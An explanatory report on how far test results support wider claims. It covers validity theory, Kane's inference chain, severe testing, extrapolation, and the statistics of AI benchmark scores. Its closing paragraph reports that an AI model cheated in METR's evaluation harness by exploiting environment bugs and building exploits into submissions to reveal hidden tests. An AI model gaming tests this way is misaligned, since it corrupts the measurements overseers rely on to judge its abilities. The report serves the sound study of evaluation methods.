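# Reading a test result within the question the test was built to answer

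## What is the narrow question behind a test result?

A test is a fixed procedure for learning about something. It yields a score, an alarm, a pass or a fail, and someone uses that result to decide whom to admit, what to release or whether to leave the building. The decision usually depends on more than the test measured. Psychologists and educational testers have studied this gap under the name "validity" since the mid-twentieth century, and researchers who test artificial intelligence (AI) systems now face the same problem. In this report, a *mechanism* is any tool or procedure that turns an observation into a result.

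A household smoke alarm is a simple test. In the common photoelectric type, a lamp shines through a chamber open to the room, and a light sensor sits outside the beam. Particles that drift into the chamber scatter light onto the sensor, and the horn sounds when the scattered light passes a set level. The alarm detects only whether the air at one spot on the ceiling holds more than a certain density of particles, but the family wants to know whether the house is safe. Silence is some evidence that it is. However, carbon monoxide is a gas and will not set off a smoke sensor, and a fire behind a closed door two floors down may burn for some time before any smoke reaches the alarm.

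A mechanism's *design question* is the question it was built to answer. The *decision question* is the one that the person using the result has to settle. The smoke alarm's design question is whether there are particles in the air, while the decision question may be "is the house safe?" Even "is there a fire?" goes a step further than the design question, because a hot shower can also set off the alarm.

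The alarm's result is still useful even though the device only detects particles. At three in the morning, a householder often only has to decide whether to get up and look, and a sounding alarm is enough to settle that, whether the cause turns out to be a fire or burnt toast. Someone who stays in bed because the alarm only detects particles understands the device but concludes far too little from its result.

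### Recovering the design question

People report test results in short phrases, such as "the alarm was quiet", "the pupil passed" or "the model got 80%", so whoever hears one has to work out what question the test answered. Six questions cover most of what they need to find out. The table applies these to the smoke alarm and to an invented case, an AI model that scored 80% on a set of programming tasks.

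| Question | Smoke alarm, silent overnight | AI model, 80% on programming tasks |
|---|---|---|
| What did the tester test? | The air in one chamber on one landing | One version of the model, inside one harness (the software that supplies its instructions, tools and memory) |
| On which inputs? | Whatever drifted up to the ceiling | 300 bug reports from public software projects |
| In what environment? | Bedroom doors shut, a window open | A machine without internet access, one hour per task |
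| How did the tester score it? | By the amount of scattered light | By the share of tasks solved |
| Against what threshold? | The level the manufacturer set | A task counts only if the code passes every automatic check |
| When? | Between eleven at night and seven | One week in March |

The *test conditions* are everything the tester held fixed in getting the result, including the time or money allowed. Together they specify the design question, which is the question the test was built to answer. For example, a design question might be whether this version of the model, in this harness, with an hour per task and no internet, wrote code that passed every check on 80% of these 300 bug reports in March. In this example, it did. Whether the model can take over maintenance work at a particular company is a decision question. The score is evidence on that question, but someone still has to work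 out how strong the evidence is. Reporting templates can keep the conditions beside the score, but many scores circulate without their conditions.

The threshold is the easiest condition to overlook, because the result doesn't include it. If a manufacturer lowers the smoke level at which an alarm sounds, the alarm will miss fewer fires but go off more often over burnt toast. Two alarms on the same ceiling can therefore respond differently to the same air, even when both work as designed.

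Four kinds of mechanism produce many of the results that people now stretch to cover wider questions:

- A benchmark records how well a system performs on a fixed set of tasks under a fixed scoring rule.
- A detector takes in the features of a single item, such as an essay or a scan, and flags the item if they pass a threshold.
- A sandbox is a restricted environment in which people run a program or an AI agent and record what it does there.
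- A correlation monitor compares the behaviour of many agents, accounts or events and flags those that vary together more than a chosen baseline.

People consult them about reasoning ability, authorship, harmlessness and collusion. No item on the list gives a direct view of any of those.

### Validity belongs to an interpretation

For much of the early twentieth century, psychologists judged a test by its correlation with some outside criterion. That works well when a criterion exists. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl give the example of an employer who does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but does care about something that the score on a block test may predict. The method fails for hostility or anxiety, which have no agreed criterion. Cronbach and Meehl wrote for those cases. They called the unseen property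 a *construct*, meaning an attribute that a theorist supposes people have and show in their test performance.

Their main illustration is a test, X, that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. If the tester claims only that X predicts this sweating, no one can ask for more than the coefficient and a statement of the experimental and sampling conditions, because there is no interpretation to dispute. If the tester claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, other interpretations become possible. For example, X may measure academic ambition, and ambitious students may sweat at bad marks. In that case, a threat to the students' money should give a different result.

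In Cronbach and Meehl's example, X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with the drop in intellectual efficiency under painful electric shock, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. It barely correlates with social class, vocational aim or value-orientation. These near-zero correlations matter as much as the high ones, because a measure of academic ambition should correlate with at least some of those things.

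The test and the sweating data are the same throughout, but the claim has become broader and so needs more evidence. This is why Cronbach and Meehl wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." A test may support some of the inferences people draw from it and not others, so they regarded "Is this test valid?" as, in one sense, a naive question.

In 1989 the American psychometrician Samuel Messick widened the idea of validity to include how scores are used. He treated it as an overall judgement of how far evidence and theory support both the inferences people draw from scores and the actions they take on them. The field's professional rulebook, the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, also widened its definition to include use. Three bodies write the *Standards* jointly: AERA (the American Educational Research Association), NCME (the National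 Council on Measurement in Education) and APA (the American Psychological Association). Their *History of the Standards* lists editions from 1966, 1974, 1985 and 1999 before the current one.

That current edition, from 2014, is free to download from AERA, APA and NCME's *Open Access files*. The three bodies define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support interpretations of test scores for proposed uses, and they call the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect. In their example, a school may use a mathematics test to place a pupil in a course, award a diploma or inform a college admission. These uses rest on separate claims, respectively that the pupil will benefit from the course, has mastered the curriculum, or will probably cope with college work. Evidence for the placement decision does not justify judging teachers by the same scores. Anyone who uses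 the scores for a purpose the developer has not supported is responsible for supplying the evidence. Since the early 1990s, Michael Kane had similarly described validation as a chain of inferences that each need support.

The definition has been relatively stable. AERA's *Standards for Education and Psychological Testing*, a set of briefing slides on the 2014 edition, described the treatment of validity as "largely unchanged". A revision is under way. The sponsoring bodies announced its committee in AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024), and NCME's *President's Message* (June 2026) reported that the work was on track for public comment in early autumn.

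### The rival view

Critics of the consensus object that it treats what a score means and whether anyone should act on it as one question. A university would be foolish to admit students by height, but a tape measure would still measure their height accurately. Shepard (2016) defends the combined definition. She argues that because test designers start from a context of use, validation research has to examine whether a test is adequate for specific purposes, and interpretation and use form one idea instead of a sequence of steps.

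*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) offers the sharpest alternative. On its account, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the measurement outcomes. Validity is then a property of the test in relation to a given attribute, and doesn't depend on anyone's purposes. It is also not a matter of degree, because the causal link either exists or doesn't. How precisely the test measures the attribute and whether using it is wise are separate questions.

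The history of the thermometer, which Cronbach and Meehl recount for their own purposes, shows how the two views differ. People began with a rough sense of hot and cold. They noticed that a column of mercury expanded roughly in step with it, and then that the mercury gave more regular results than touch did. Eventually physicists worked out the kinetic theory, which explained why. For Cronbach and Meehl, each stage strengthened the case for reading the column as temperature. On the causal account, the thermometer was valid from the first day because heat was already expanding the mercury, and only people's knowledge of this grew.

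The disagreement changes what a researcher looks for. Borsboom and colleagues want validation research to study the processes through which the attribute affects the score, rather than the score's correlations with other attributes. Shoe size shows why such correlations are not enough. Among primary-school children it correlates with reading skill, because both increase with age, so you could make a fair guess at a child's reading from shoe size alone. But learning to read does not make feet grow, so shoe size does not measure reading, however well it predicts it. It would also stop predicting reading in a class of children all born in the same month.

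The two views also differ on what went wrong when a family dies of carbon monoxide poisoning under a silent smoke alarm. A follower of the causal account can call the alarm a valid test of particle density that people misused, while under the *Standards* definition the interpretation "silence means the house is safe" had little validity. The inference is wrong on either view, so the choice of word matters little to someone deciding what to do about a result. The *Standards* usage is more convenient for that person because it ties validity to the interpretation or use on which the decision depends. The causal requirement still applies whenever someone claims that a test *measures* something rather than predicts it.

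### Construct, internal and external validity

Three qualified terms recur in the literature, and each concerns a different kind of claim.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct. A pupil who is good at algebra but reads English slowly will do badly on a mathematics test made of long word problems, so the score reflects reading as well as mathematics. Testers call this construct-irrelevant variance. The opposite problem is construct underrepresentation, where the test leaves out part of what it should cover. For example, an anxiety test that records only racing pulses and sweating does not measure worry.

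*Internal validity* is how well the evidence supports a causal claim about what happened in the study. Suppose a school gives its morning classes a new textbook, leaves its afternoon classes with the old one, and finds that the morning classes learn more. The new textbook may have caused the difference, but the time of day may have too, since children who are tired after lunch learn less.

*External validity* is how well the evidence supports applying a finding to other people, places or times. Assigning the books at random would remove the doubt about the hour, but the trial would still show only that the book helped in that school, in that year, with teachers who may have volunteered.

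### Three faults with different remedies

A test result can mislead someone because it is wrong, because it is uncertain, or because it is correct but the person used it to answer a different question. People often blame all three on an unreliable test and then choose the wrong fix.

A test result is wrong when it is false as an answer to the question the test was designed for. For example, a smoke alarm gives a wrong result if dust has clogged its chamber and it stays silent while smoke fills the landing. An error in an exam's answer key also produces wrong results until someone corrects it.

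A result is uncertain when it could easily have come out differently by chance. A model that solves 16 of 20 tasks scores 80%. If the tasks are independent draws from a large pool, the standard error of that score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20), or about 9 percentage points, so a model of the same ability might well have scored 70% or 90%. More measurement reduces this kind of uncertainty. With 2,000 tasks, the standard error falls below 1 point.

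When a correct test result is used to answer a different question, fixing or repeating the test doesn't help. Testing a model on 2,000 tasks from one pool gives a precise estimate of its performance on that pool, but little information about other kinds of work. Similarly, a more sensitive smoke alarm doesn't make a family safer from carbon monoxide. The user needs a different test, a more modest conclusion or, in some cases, separate evidence that connects the test conditions to the setting where the decision applies.

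A surprise in use is not enough to identify the fault behind it. Cronbach and Meehl faced a version of this difficulty with failed predictions. The test may not measure the construct, the theory that generated the prediction may be false, or the study may have tested the prediction poorly. Faults can also occur together, as when a noisy score on a faulty set of questions is used for a decision that the questions don't address. To help separate the faults, one can imagine running the same test under the same conditions, with a flawless instrument and unlimited repetitions. If that would settle the decision, the remedy is a better or longer test. Otherwise, improving the existing test will not settle it.

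## When does a result support a claim wider than the test?

A test result supports a wider claim only with further assumptions, and the claim is only as strong as the evidence for them. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) write this as M(F) ∧ A → I, where M(F) is the measurements on a set of machine-learning models F, I is the inference someone wants to draw, and A is the assumptions that make the inference follow. For the model that solved 80% of 300 public bug reports, the inference might be "this model can maintain our company's software". The assumptions would then include that the company's bugs resemble the public ones and that the company would want to keep code that passes automatic checks. An announcement can give the score and the conclusion without mentioning either assumption.

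### Kane's chain

Michael Kane's account of validity is a method for finding A. An evaluator starts from what the tester observed, follows the reasoning through to the decision, and writes down each step that could fail. Kane usually describes four steps. *Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) explains them for tests of health professionals.

Suppose a trainee doctor inserts a needle into the spine of a mannequin while an examiner fills in a checklist. The hospital has to decide whether to let her treat patients unsupervised. The table lists the four links between the checklist and that decision.

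| Link | What it assumes | Evidence that bears on it | An example for the trainee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring: from observation to score | The score captures what mattered in the performance | How the developers wrote and tried out the checklist; how they chose and trained the raters | Two examiners who watch the same video give similar marks |
| Generalization: from the score to similar tasks | The score reflects performance across the whole range of test tasks | The sampling plan, the number of tasks, and the agreement between tasks and between raters | She does about as well on another mannequin with another examiner |
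| Extrapolation: from those tasks to the world | Performance in the test reflects performance in real life | The realism of the test; correlations with measures from practice; differences between experts and novices | Trainees with high scores need fewer attempts on real patients |
| Decision: from the world to an action | Acting on the performance does more good than harm | The effects of using the test, including the effects of the pass mark | Patients fare no worse when the hospital relies on the test |

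Strong evidence for one link between a test result and a wider claim doesn't strengthen the other links. Even if ten examiners agree perfectly on how well a trainee performed on a mannequin, the hospital still doesn't know how the trainee will cope with a frightened patient who moves.

Cook and Hatala's example for the decision link is the blood test for prostate-specific antigen. The test is highly reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer, but by the time they wrote, medical bodies no longer widely recommended it for screening. Many men without cancer have high levels, so screening led to needless biopsies and anxiety, and treating the cancers it found often didn't help the patients. Doctors still found the test useful for following men after treatment for a known cancer. Critics of the combined definition of validity, including Cizek in *Validating test score meaning and defending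 test score use*, would study the decision link separately, but someone still has to supply the evidence for it before the hospital acts.

Kane divides the work into two stages. Before collecting evidence, the evaluator lists the assumptions, picks out the most doubtful and plans how to check them. Afterwards, the evaluator judges whether the evidence supports the intended use. The order matters because evaluators otherwise tend to collect whatever evidence is easiest to get. *The interpretation-use argument* points out that Kane offered the four links as examples, not as a checklist, and that their number should depend on the claim.

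Each uncertain link added to a chain of argument lowers confidence in the whole chain. If someone is 90% confident of each of four links, given that the earlier ones hold, their confidence that all four hold is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. With two links it is 81%. A decision-maker who can replace a long argument with a direct check in the right setting will usually benefit.

### The chain in machine learning

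Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt Kane's links for benchmarks. They give three conditions that are together sufficient for generalization: the test data are independent of the model, each item is an independent draw from the same population, and there are enough items. A researcher can then treat the error on the test items as an estimate of the expected error on new items from that population. Claims about other populations need further conditions.

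Freiesleben and Zezulka's main example is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that computer-vision researchers used as a benchmark. The best reported error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. To conclude that programs had improved at classifying images in general, a researcher has to argue from the test photographs to new photographs of the same kind, then to other collections, and finally to image classification as such. They call that final step conceptualization. It depends partly on whether the scoring rule reflects success at the task, and ImageNet's rule had a flaw. A program could name five objects for each photograph and got full credit if one of them matched the label. It could get full credit for a photograph of a miniature schnauzer by answering "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan", while a program that gave several sensible descriptions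 of a dog in a street but omitted the official label would get none.

Freiesleben and Zezulka respond by narrowing the claim. Absolute error rates change sharply from one collection to another, but the models' ranking mostly stays the same, so they accept ImageNet as evidence of which models are better but not of how often a model will err elsewhere. They also treat Kane's account as compatible with the causal account of Borsboom and colleagues. They read the causal account as describing what it is for a test to measure something, and Kane's as describing how to justify a conclusion from the test.

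*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) starts with the claim instead of the test, and distinguishes claims about a criterion, which someone could observe directly, from claims about a construct. Suppose a model solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. The claim that it can also answer questions from a linear algebra textbook is about a criterion. Researchers can test whether Olympiad scores predict textbook scores, and the prediction may be useful even if nobody agrees on what the Olympiad measures. The claim that the model reasons about mathematics like a human expert is about a construct. It needs evidence that the score rises and falls with other measures of reasoning, and that it doesn't only reflect something else, such as memory.

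GPQA is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that experts wrote to be hard to answer with a web search. If the questions cover the three sciences well, a model's score would support a claim about how well it answers questions of that type. To support a broader claim about scientific question-answering, researchers would have to show that GPQA scores correlate with something like scores on real graduate examinations, and the paper that introduced GPQA reported no such correlations. To conclude that a high-scoring model could diagnose patients, they would also have to show that GPQA and diagnosis draw on the same abilities.

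### How far a result should move a belief

Kane's chain identifies the assumptions that need evidence. It has no scale for how much a particular observation should change anyone's mind. For that, statisticians use the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false:

likelihood ratio = P(result | claim true) / P(result | claim false)

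The odds on the claim after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. If the ratio is 1, the odds stay the same, because the result was equally likely whether the claim was true or false.

Suppose a model fails a task, and someone concludes that it cannot do the task at all. A model that truly cannot do it fails every time, so the top of the fraction is 1. The bottom is the probability that a capable model would fail as well. If the instructions are confusing and the time is short, that might be 60%. The ratio is then 1/0.6, or about 1.67, and even odds rise to 1.67 to 1, which is a probability of 62.5%. On a test that a capable model would fail only 10% of the time, the ratio is 10 and the probability rises to 91%. The model did the same thing in both cases. (Even odds are a convenience here. Where a property is rare, its base rate has a large effect on the final figure.)

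The tester can measure the bottom of the fraction instead of guessing it, for example by giving the task to a person or model known to be capable, with the same tools and time limit, and counting the failures. Laboratory scientists run positive controls for the same reason. If a sample known to contain a virus tests negative for it, they don't trust the other negatives from that batch.

Repeating a failed test helps if the cause of failure varies from run to run, but not if it stays the same. Suppose a capable model has a 60% chance of failing through bad luck on each run. It would fail five times in a row with a probability of 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so five failures would raise the probability that the model is incapable from 50% to 93%. Now suppose the 60% is instead the chance that the harness lacks a tool the task requires. A capable model would fail all five runs without the tool and pass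 all five with it, so the probability of incapacity would be 62.5% after five failures, the same as after one. Checking the harness would resolve this doubt.

### Severe tests

In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo argues that passing a test supports a claim only if the claim would probably have failed the test had it been false. She calls this the severity requirement. If a driving examiner passes everyone, a pass is no evidence that a particular candidate can drive, however well that candidate drove.

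An AI agent completes 20 runs without a harmful action, and its developer claims that it fails less than 5% of the time. If the true failure rate were exactly 5% and the runs were independent, the probability of 20 clean runs would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The test would have had only about a 64% chance of revealing a failure, so the claim has not passed a severe test. A failure rate well above 5% would have been easier to detect, as the table shows.

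| True failure rate | Probability of 20 clean runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 20% | 1% | 14 |

Twenty clean runs are good evidence that the failure rate is below about 14%, because at that rate a clean record would occur only 5% of the time. Dismissing the result as "only 20 runs" ignores this evidence, but the evidence is too weak to report the agent as safe.

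The bound covers only runs under the same conditions. If all 20 runs took place on a machine without internet access, they don't limit the rate of failures that need a connection, and 20,000 more offline runs wouldn't either. The calculation also assumes the runs are independent. If a model answers a task almost identically each time, repeating that task 20 times is closer to one run than to 20 independent runs.

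Severity also depends on how the tester got the result. Suppose a developer runs 20 cases, patches the agent wherever it fails, and reruns the same cases until the agent passes them all. The agent would eventually pass whether or not it improved on anything else, so the result could not have revealed a high failure rate on other cases. This procedure violates Freiesleben and Zezulka's condition that the test data be independent of the model. Using 20 new cases would restore some of the test's severity.

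Mayo doesn't assign probabilities to hypotheses, so she would not accept the 91% in the earlier example as a measure of support for incapacity. Her disagreement with Bayesian statisticians, who do assign them, has limited effect here because both sides need to know how often the test would give this result if the claim were false.

### Why success and failure have unequal weight

Saying that a model *can* do a task, in the plain sense, means that it does the task under some conditions, so one genuine success supports the claim, at least for the conditions tested. Saying that it *cannot* means that it would fail under any conditions, even with better instructions, more time, other tools or further training. A single failure rules out very few of the conditions under which the model might succeed.

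A pass and a failure on the same test can differ greatly in strength as evidence. Suppose a capable model passes 40% of the time, and an incapable one passes 2% of the time because the automatic check occasionally accepts a wrong answer. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.40/0.02, or 20, in favour of capability, and raises a 50% probability of capability to 95%. A failure has a ratio of 0.98/0.60, or about 1.6, in favour of incapacity, and raises a 50% probability of incapacity to only 62%.

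A success shows that a model has an ability only if the success is genuine. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that guesses at random is right a quarter of the time, so a correct answer is at most four times as likely from a model with the ability as from one that guesses. A model that saw the answer during training can also pass without the ability. Even a genuine success in one harness is weak evidence of success in another, and no evidence that the model will succeed every time. For claims about reliability, a failure is more informative than a success, because one failure refutes "it never fails" while one success does little to confirm it.

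Evidence of inability can still accumulate as people rule out other explanations for failure. The Fragile Families Challenge, which Freiesleben and Zezulka use as their second case study, shows how much work this takes. In 2017 its organizers gave researchers data from a long-running survey of American families, many of them poor, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15, such as a teenager's school grades or whether the household had suffered material hardship. The researchers submitted 160 models. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average from the training data, the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for a lay-off.

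The result does not show that nobody can predict how lives turn out. One team's poor choice of method is unlikely to explain it, since the test included 160 models of many kinds. But the data covered only 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables for each, so a larger sample might have produced better models. The survey may also have missed important factors. When researchers later interviewed 40 of the children and their families, they found that a strong social network outside her immediate family had contributed a lot to one teenager's unexpectedly good grades. The survey had no question about such networks. Other outcomes have proved easier to predict. In one study of people in their forties, predictions of hourly wages scored 0.53 on the same scale.

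Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore reject the claim that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable. They do accept that predictions from the data researchers typically have are very likely to be poor, especially for young people in marginalized groups. This matters for a government that plans to allocate services by algorithm, because the government would have the same kind of data.

### Carrying a finding to a new setting

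Extrapolation is often the hardest step, and philosophers have studied it mainly in medicine and social policy. Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher of science, separates the claim that a policy works somewhere from the claim that it will work for us. Her examples include a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, which provided extra food for young children and taught mothers how to feed them. Malnutrition fell there, but when Bangladesh adopted a similar programme, it had little effect. According to one explanation Cartwright discusses, teaching the mothers could change little in many Bangladeshi homes because their husbands did the shopping and their mothers-in-law ran the kitchen.

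Cartwright calls the conditions that a cause needs to have its effect "support factors". A well-run trial can show that a programme worked without revealing which support factors it relied on, since they were present throughout. To expect the same effect elsewhere, a planner needs evidence that the cause can work the same way there and that its support factors are in place, and repeating the trial in Tamil Nadu would not provide either kind of evidence.

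Trials that measure how much an AI system helps its users have the same limits. When the users are practised, the result may depend on their skill at writing instructions, much as the nutrition programme depended on who ran the kitchen. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating a single study as evidence about one configuration and stating the users, tasks and setting for which the finding should hold. It also recommends that researchers say what further evidence would extend the finding.

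But such evidence may be available only to someone who already knows the answer. Daniel Steel, another philosopher of science, called this problem the extrapolator's circle in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*. Toxicologists give a chemical to rats because they cannot ethically give it to people. To apply the result to people, they have to know that people resemble rats in the respects that matter. If they find this out by learning how people react to the chemical, they no longer need the rats.

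Steel's solution is to compare the two cases only at the points where they are likely to differ. His example is aflatoxin B1, a poison from a mould that grows on peanuts and maize. It causes liver cancer in rats at doses that mice tolerate, so a toxicologist needs to know which animal is the better guide to humans. In both species the liver turns the poison into a compound that damages DNA, but mice neutralize that compound much more efficiently. Researchers can study the neutralizing step in human liver tissue without exposing anyone to the poison, and human liver is closer to the rat's in this respect. This comparison requires learning something about humans, but much less than the answer to the original question, so it avoids the circle.

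Extending a result this way requires knowing the mechanism well enough to say where a difference could arise. Researchers rarely know an AI model that well. Salaudeen and colleagues observe that the field lacks an explicit account of how constructs such as reasoning relate to one another and to performance on particular tasks. Evaluators can still check directly by trying the model on a sample of cases from the new setting, if they can get some.

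### Does strict narrowness make every test useless?

A critic might object that these requirements would rule out every use of a result, since every use differs from the test in some respect, if only in its date. If a result holds strictly for its own conditions, nobody may use a model's score from March to decide anything in April. Cook and Hatala seem to accept that premise when they write that validity evidence, strictly speaking, applies only to the purpose, context and group of learners in which researchers collected it.

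They add that educators routinely use existing evidence in new situations, after considering how the differences might affect it. Most differences are harmless, and people know why. Someone who tests a smoke alarm on Sunday has no reason to test it again on Monday, because nothing in the alarm depends on the day of the week. This knowledge is so familiar that nobody bothers to state it, but it is already *bridging evidence*, meaning separate evidence that what held under the test conditions also holds where the decision applies.

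Where a difference might matter, an evaluator can collect bridging evidence for that step. Suppose the company considering the bug-fixing model tests it in the same harness on 50 bugs that the company's engineers fixed last year. The model's code passes every check on 30 of them. The engineers read those 30 solutions and judge that they would have accepted 21. The company can now say that the model produces acceptable code for about 42% of such bugs, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

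That claim is wider than the public score because it concerns the company's own software and code worth keeping. The 42% figure is also roughly half of the original 80%. The company can name some remaining limits. For example, the sample left out bugs that the engineers never managed to fix, and the next version of the model may behave differently. If the company only wants help with routine repairs that an engineer will review, 42% may be enough. Using the model without review would require stronger evidence, because more would depend on the remaining assumptions.

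Salaudeen and colleagues reply similarly to critics of benchmarks. Olympiad scores may support a well-defined claim about other mathematics problems even if they are a poor measure of reasoning. Discarding the scores because they don't support the broadest claim wastes information, and no one can build a new test for every claim.

Sometimes nobody can collect enough cases from the setting that matters, for example when the failure is rare. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs, a tester needs about 30,000 runs. At an hour each, that is more than three years of machine time. A laboratory with enough machines could finish in days, but the runs would also have to resemble real use closely enough to include whatever rare circumstance causes the failure. A tester who doesn't know what that circumstance is can't be sure the runs include it.

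New events have no past cases to sample. Testers can construct situations that ought to provoke the behaviour they fear, and a failure there is a real finding, for the same reason that one success shows an ability. A clean record is harder to interpret, because it bears on the real event only if the model would behave the same way then, and nobody has yet seen that event. Steel's circle applies here too, with less hope of a partial comparison. Engineers can estimate the force of a flood larger than any on record because they have well-tested equations for how water behaves, but nobody has comparable equations for an AI model in a situation unlike any it has met.

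## What does a benchmark score tell you?

A benchmark score is usually a proportion, such as 70% of questions answered correctly. It can describe how a model does on those particular questions, or estimate how the model would do on the wider population of questions they represent. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues call the first *benchmark accuracy* and the second *generalized accuracy* in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February 2026. Evaluators often give a single percentage without saying which accuracy they mean, although the two have different margins of error.

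### One percentage, two margins of error

Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions, and model A, which answers each of them the same way every time, gets 140 right. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 70%, and running the test again would give the same score. Its generalized accuracy is less certain, because the benchmark could have contained a different 200 questions, which might have suited the model better or worse. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or 3.2 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 64% to 76%.

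Most models vary their answers from run to run. Let p be the probability that the model answers a given question correctly, n the number of questions and k the number of runs per question. The variance of the estimate (the square of its standard error) is then:

for benchmark accuracy: average of p(1 − p) / (n × k)

for generalized accuracy: average of p(1 − p) / (n × k) + variance of p / n

The term shared by both variances comes from the model's inconsistency on any one question, and it shrinks with more runs. The variance for generalized accuracy has an extra term that comes from differences between questions and shrinks only with more questions. Because this extra term is itself a variance, it can't be negative, so the interval for generalized accuracy is at least as wide as the other.

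Two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark without differing clearly on the population. Suppose model B, which is equally consistent, gets 148 of the 200 questions right. B is better on this benchmark by 4 points, with no uncertainty. But the models' results differ on only 40 questions: only B is right on 24 of them, and only A is right on the other 16. Forty tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly about 27% of the time, so this is weak evidence that B would also do better on new questions. With 2,000 questions and the same proportions, B's lead would be 4 points give or take 2, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

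Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (a subset of the GPQA science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks), and Global-MMLU Lite (which covers several languages). NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that on GPQA-Diamond some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. It also describes a common error, in which evaluators divide the standard deviation of the results by √n to get an interval for benchmark accuracy. The resulting interval is valid for generalized accuracy but much too wide for benchmark accuracy.

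The report recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each question together. This narrows the interval for generalized accuracy but requires further assumptions, some of which an evaluator can check. It can also separate a model's inconsistency on the same question from differences between questions. A set of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables of data and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. The models were more consistent on each table problem than on each logic problem, but their success varied more between table problems. By the formulas above, an evaluator who wants a more precise score on the table task should mostly add questions, while extra runs would help relatively more on the logic task.

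Which accuracy to use depends on the purpose. Benchmark accuracy is enough for a developer who runs the same questions before and after an update to check whether it damaged the model. Someone choosing a model to answer new questions needs generalized accuracy, and should ignore many of the small gaps on public leaderboards.

### What the questions represent

Generalized accuracy belongs to the generalization link in Kane's chain, so it depends on the questions resembling a sample from some population that a reader could describe. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how often benchmark designers meet such requirements. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A keyword search left 2,189, and an AI model screened those down to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers kept 445 that introduced a new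 benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and recorded how each defined, sampled and scored what it measured.

Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined the property they set out to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of these definitions to be contested, such as that of "harmlessness", which has many possible meanings. That leaves about 41% of the articles with a widely agreed definition. Some evidence that the benchmark measured the intended property appeared in 53.4% of the articles, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A reader who knows the number of questions can calculate a rough standard error. The comparison between models A and B above also requires their results on each question, which a table of scores omits.

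Random sampling was also uncommon, with only 17.1% of the benchmarks using it for any of their questions. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American school mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, and language models struggle with larger numbers. A set of AIME problems could therefore give a precise estimate of success on similar problems but a misleading estimate of success on the same mathematics with awkward numbers.

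The percentages in the review depend on the reviewers' judgement. A second reviewer checked 46 of the articles, and agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review covers only academic conferences, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Its finding that nearly every article had at least one weakness is less serious than it sounds, because the reviewers checked each article for many features and few benchmarks need all of them.

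A contested definition also does less harm than a missing one. If designers explain what they mean by "reasoning", a reader who prefers another meaning can still use the score as a measure of what the designers meant. Bean and colleagues read GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic word problems, in this way. They find it generally valid for measuring performance on such problems, though they think scores rose over time partly because models had seen the questions. They doubt the use of GSM8K scores as evidence about logical reasoning as a whole.

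### The scoring rule is part of the question

Changing how a test is scored can change a result much more than the choice of questions does. A clear recent example comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines METR's measure, the *time horizon*, as the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The paper reports a time horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3.

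METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the time horizon is calculated. METR has more than a hundred tasks and pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them, then averages the times of those who succeed. It runs the AI model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures task difficulty, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works unattended for two hours. The model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so it isn't 50% on every two-hour task. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

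In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in its standard harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it gains by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a method the task forbids. In some runs, Sol built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The measured horizon therefore depended on how METR treated the runs in which Sol cheated.

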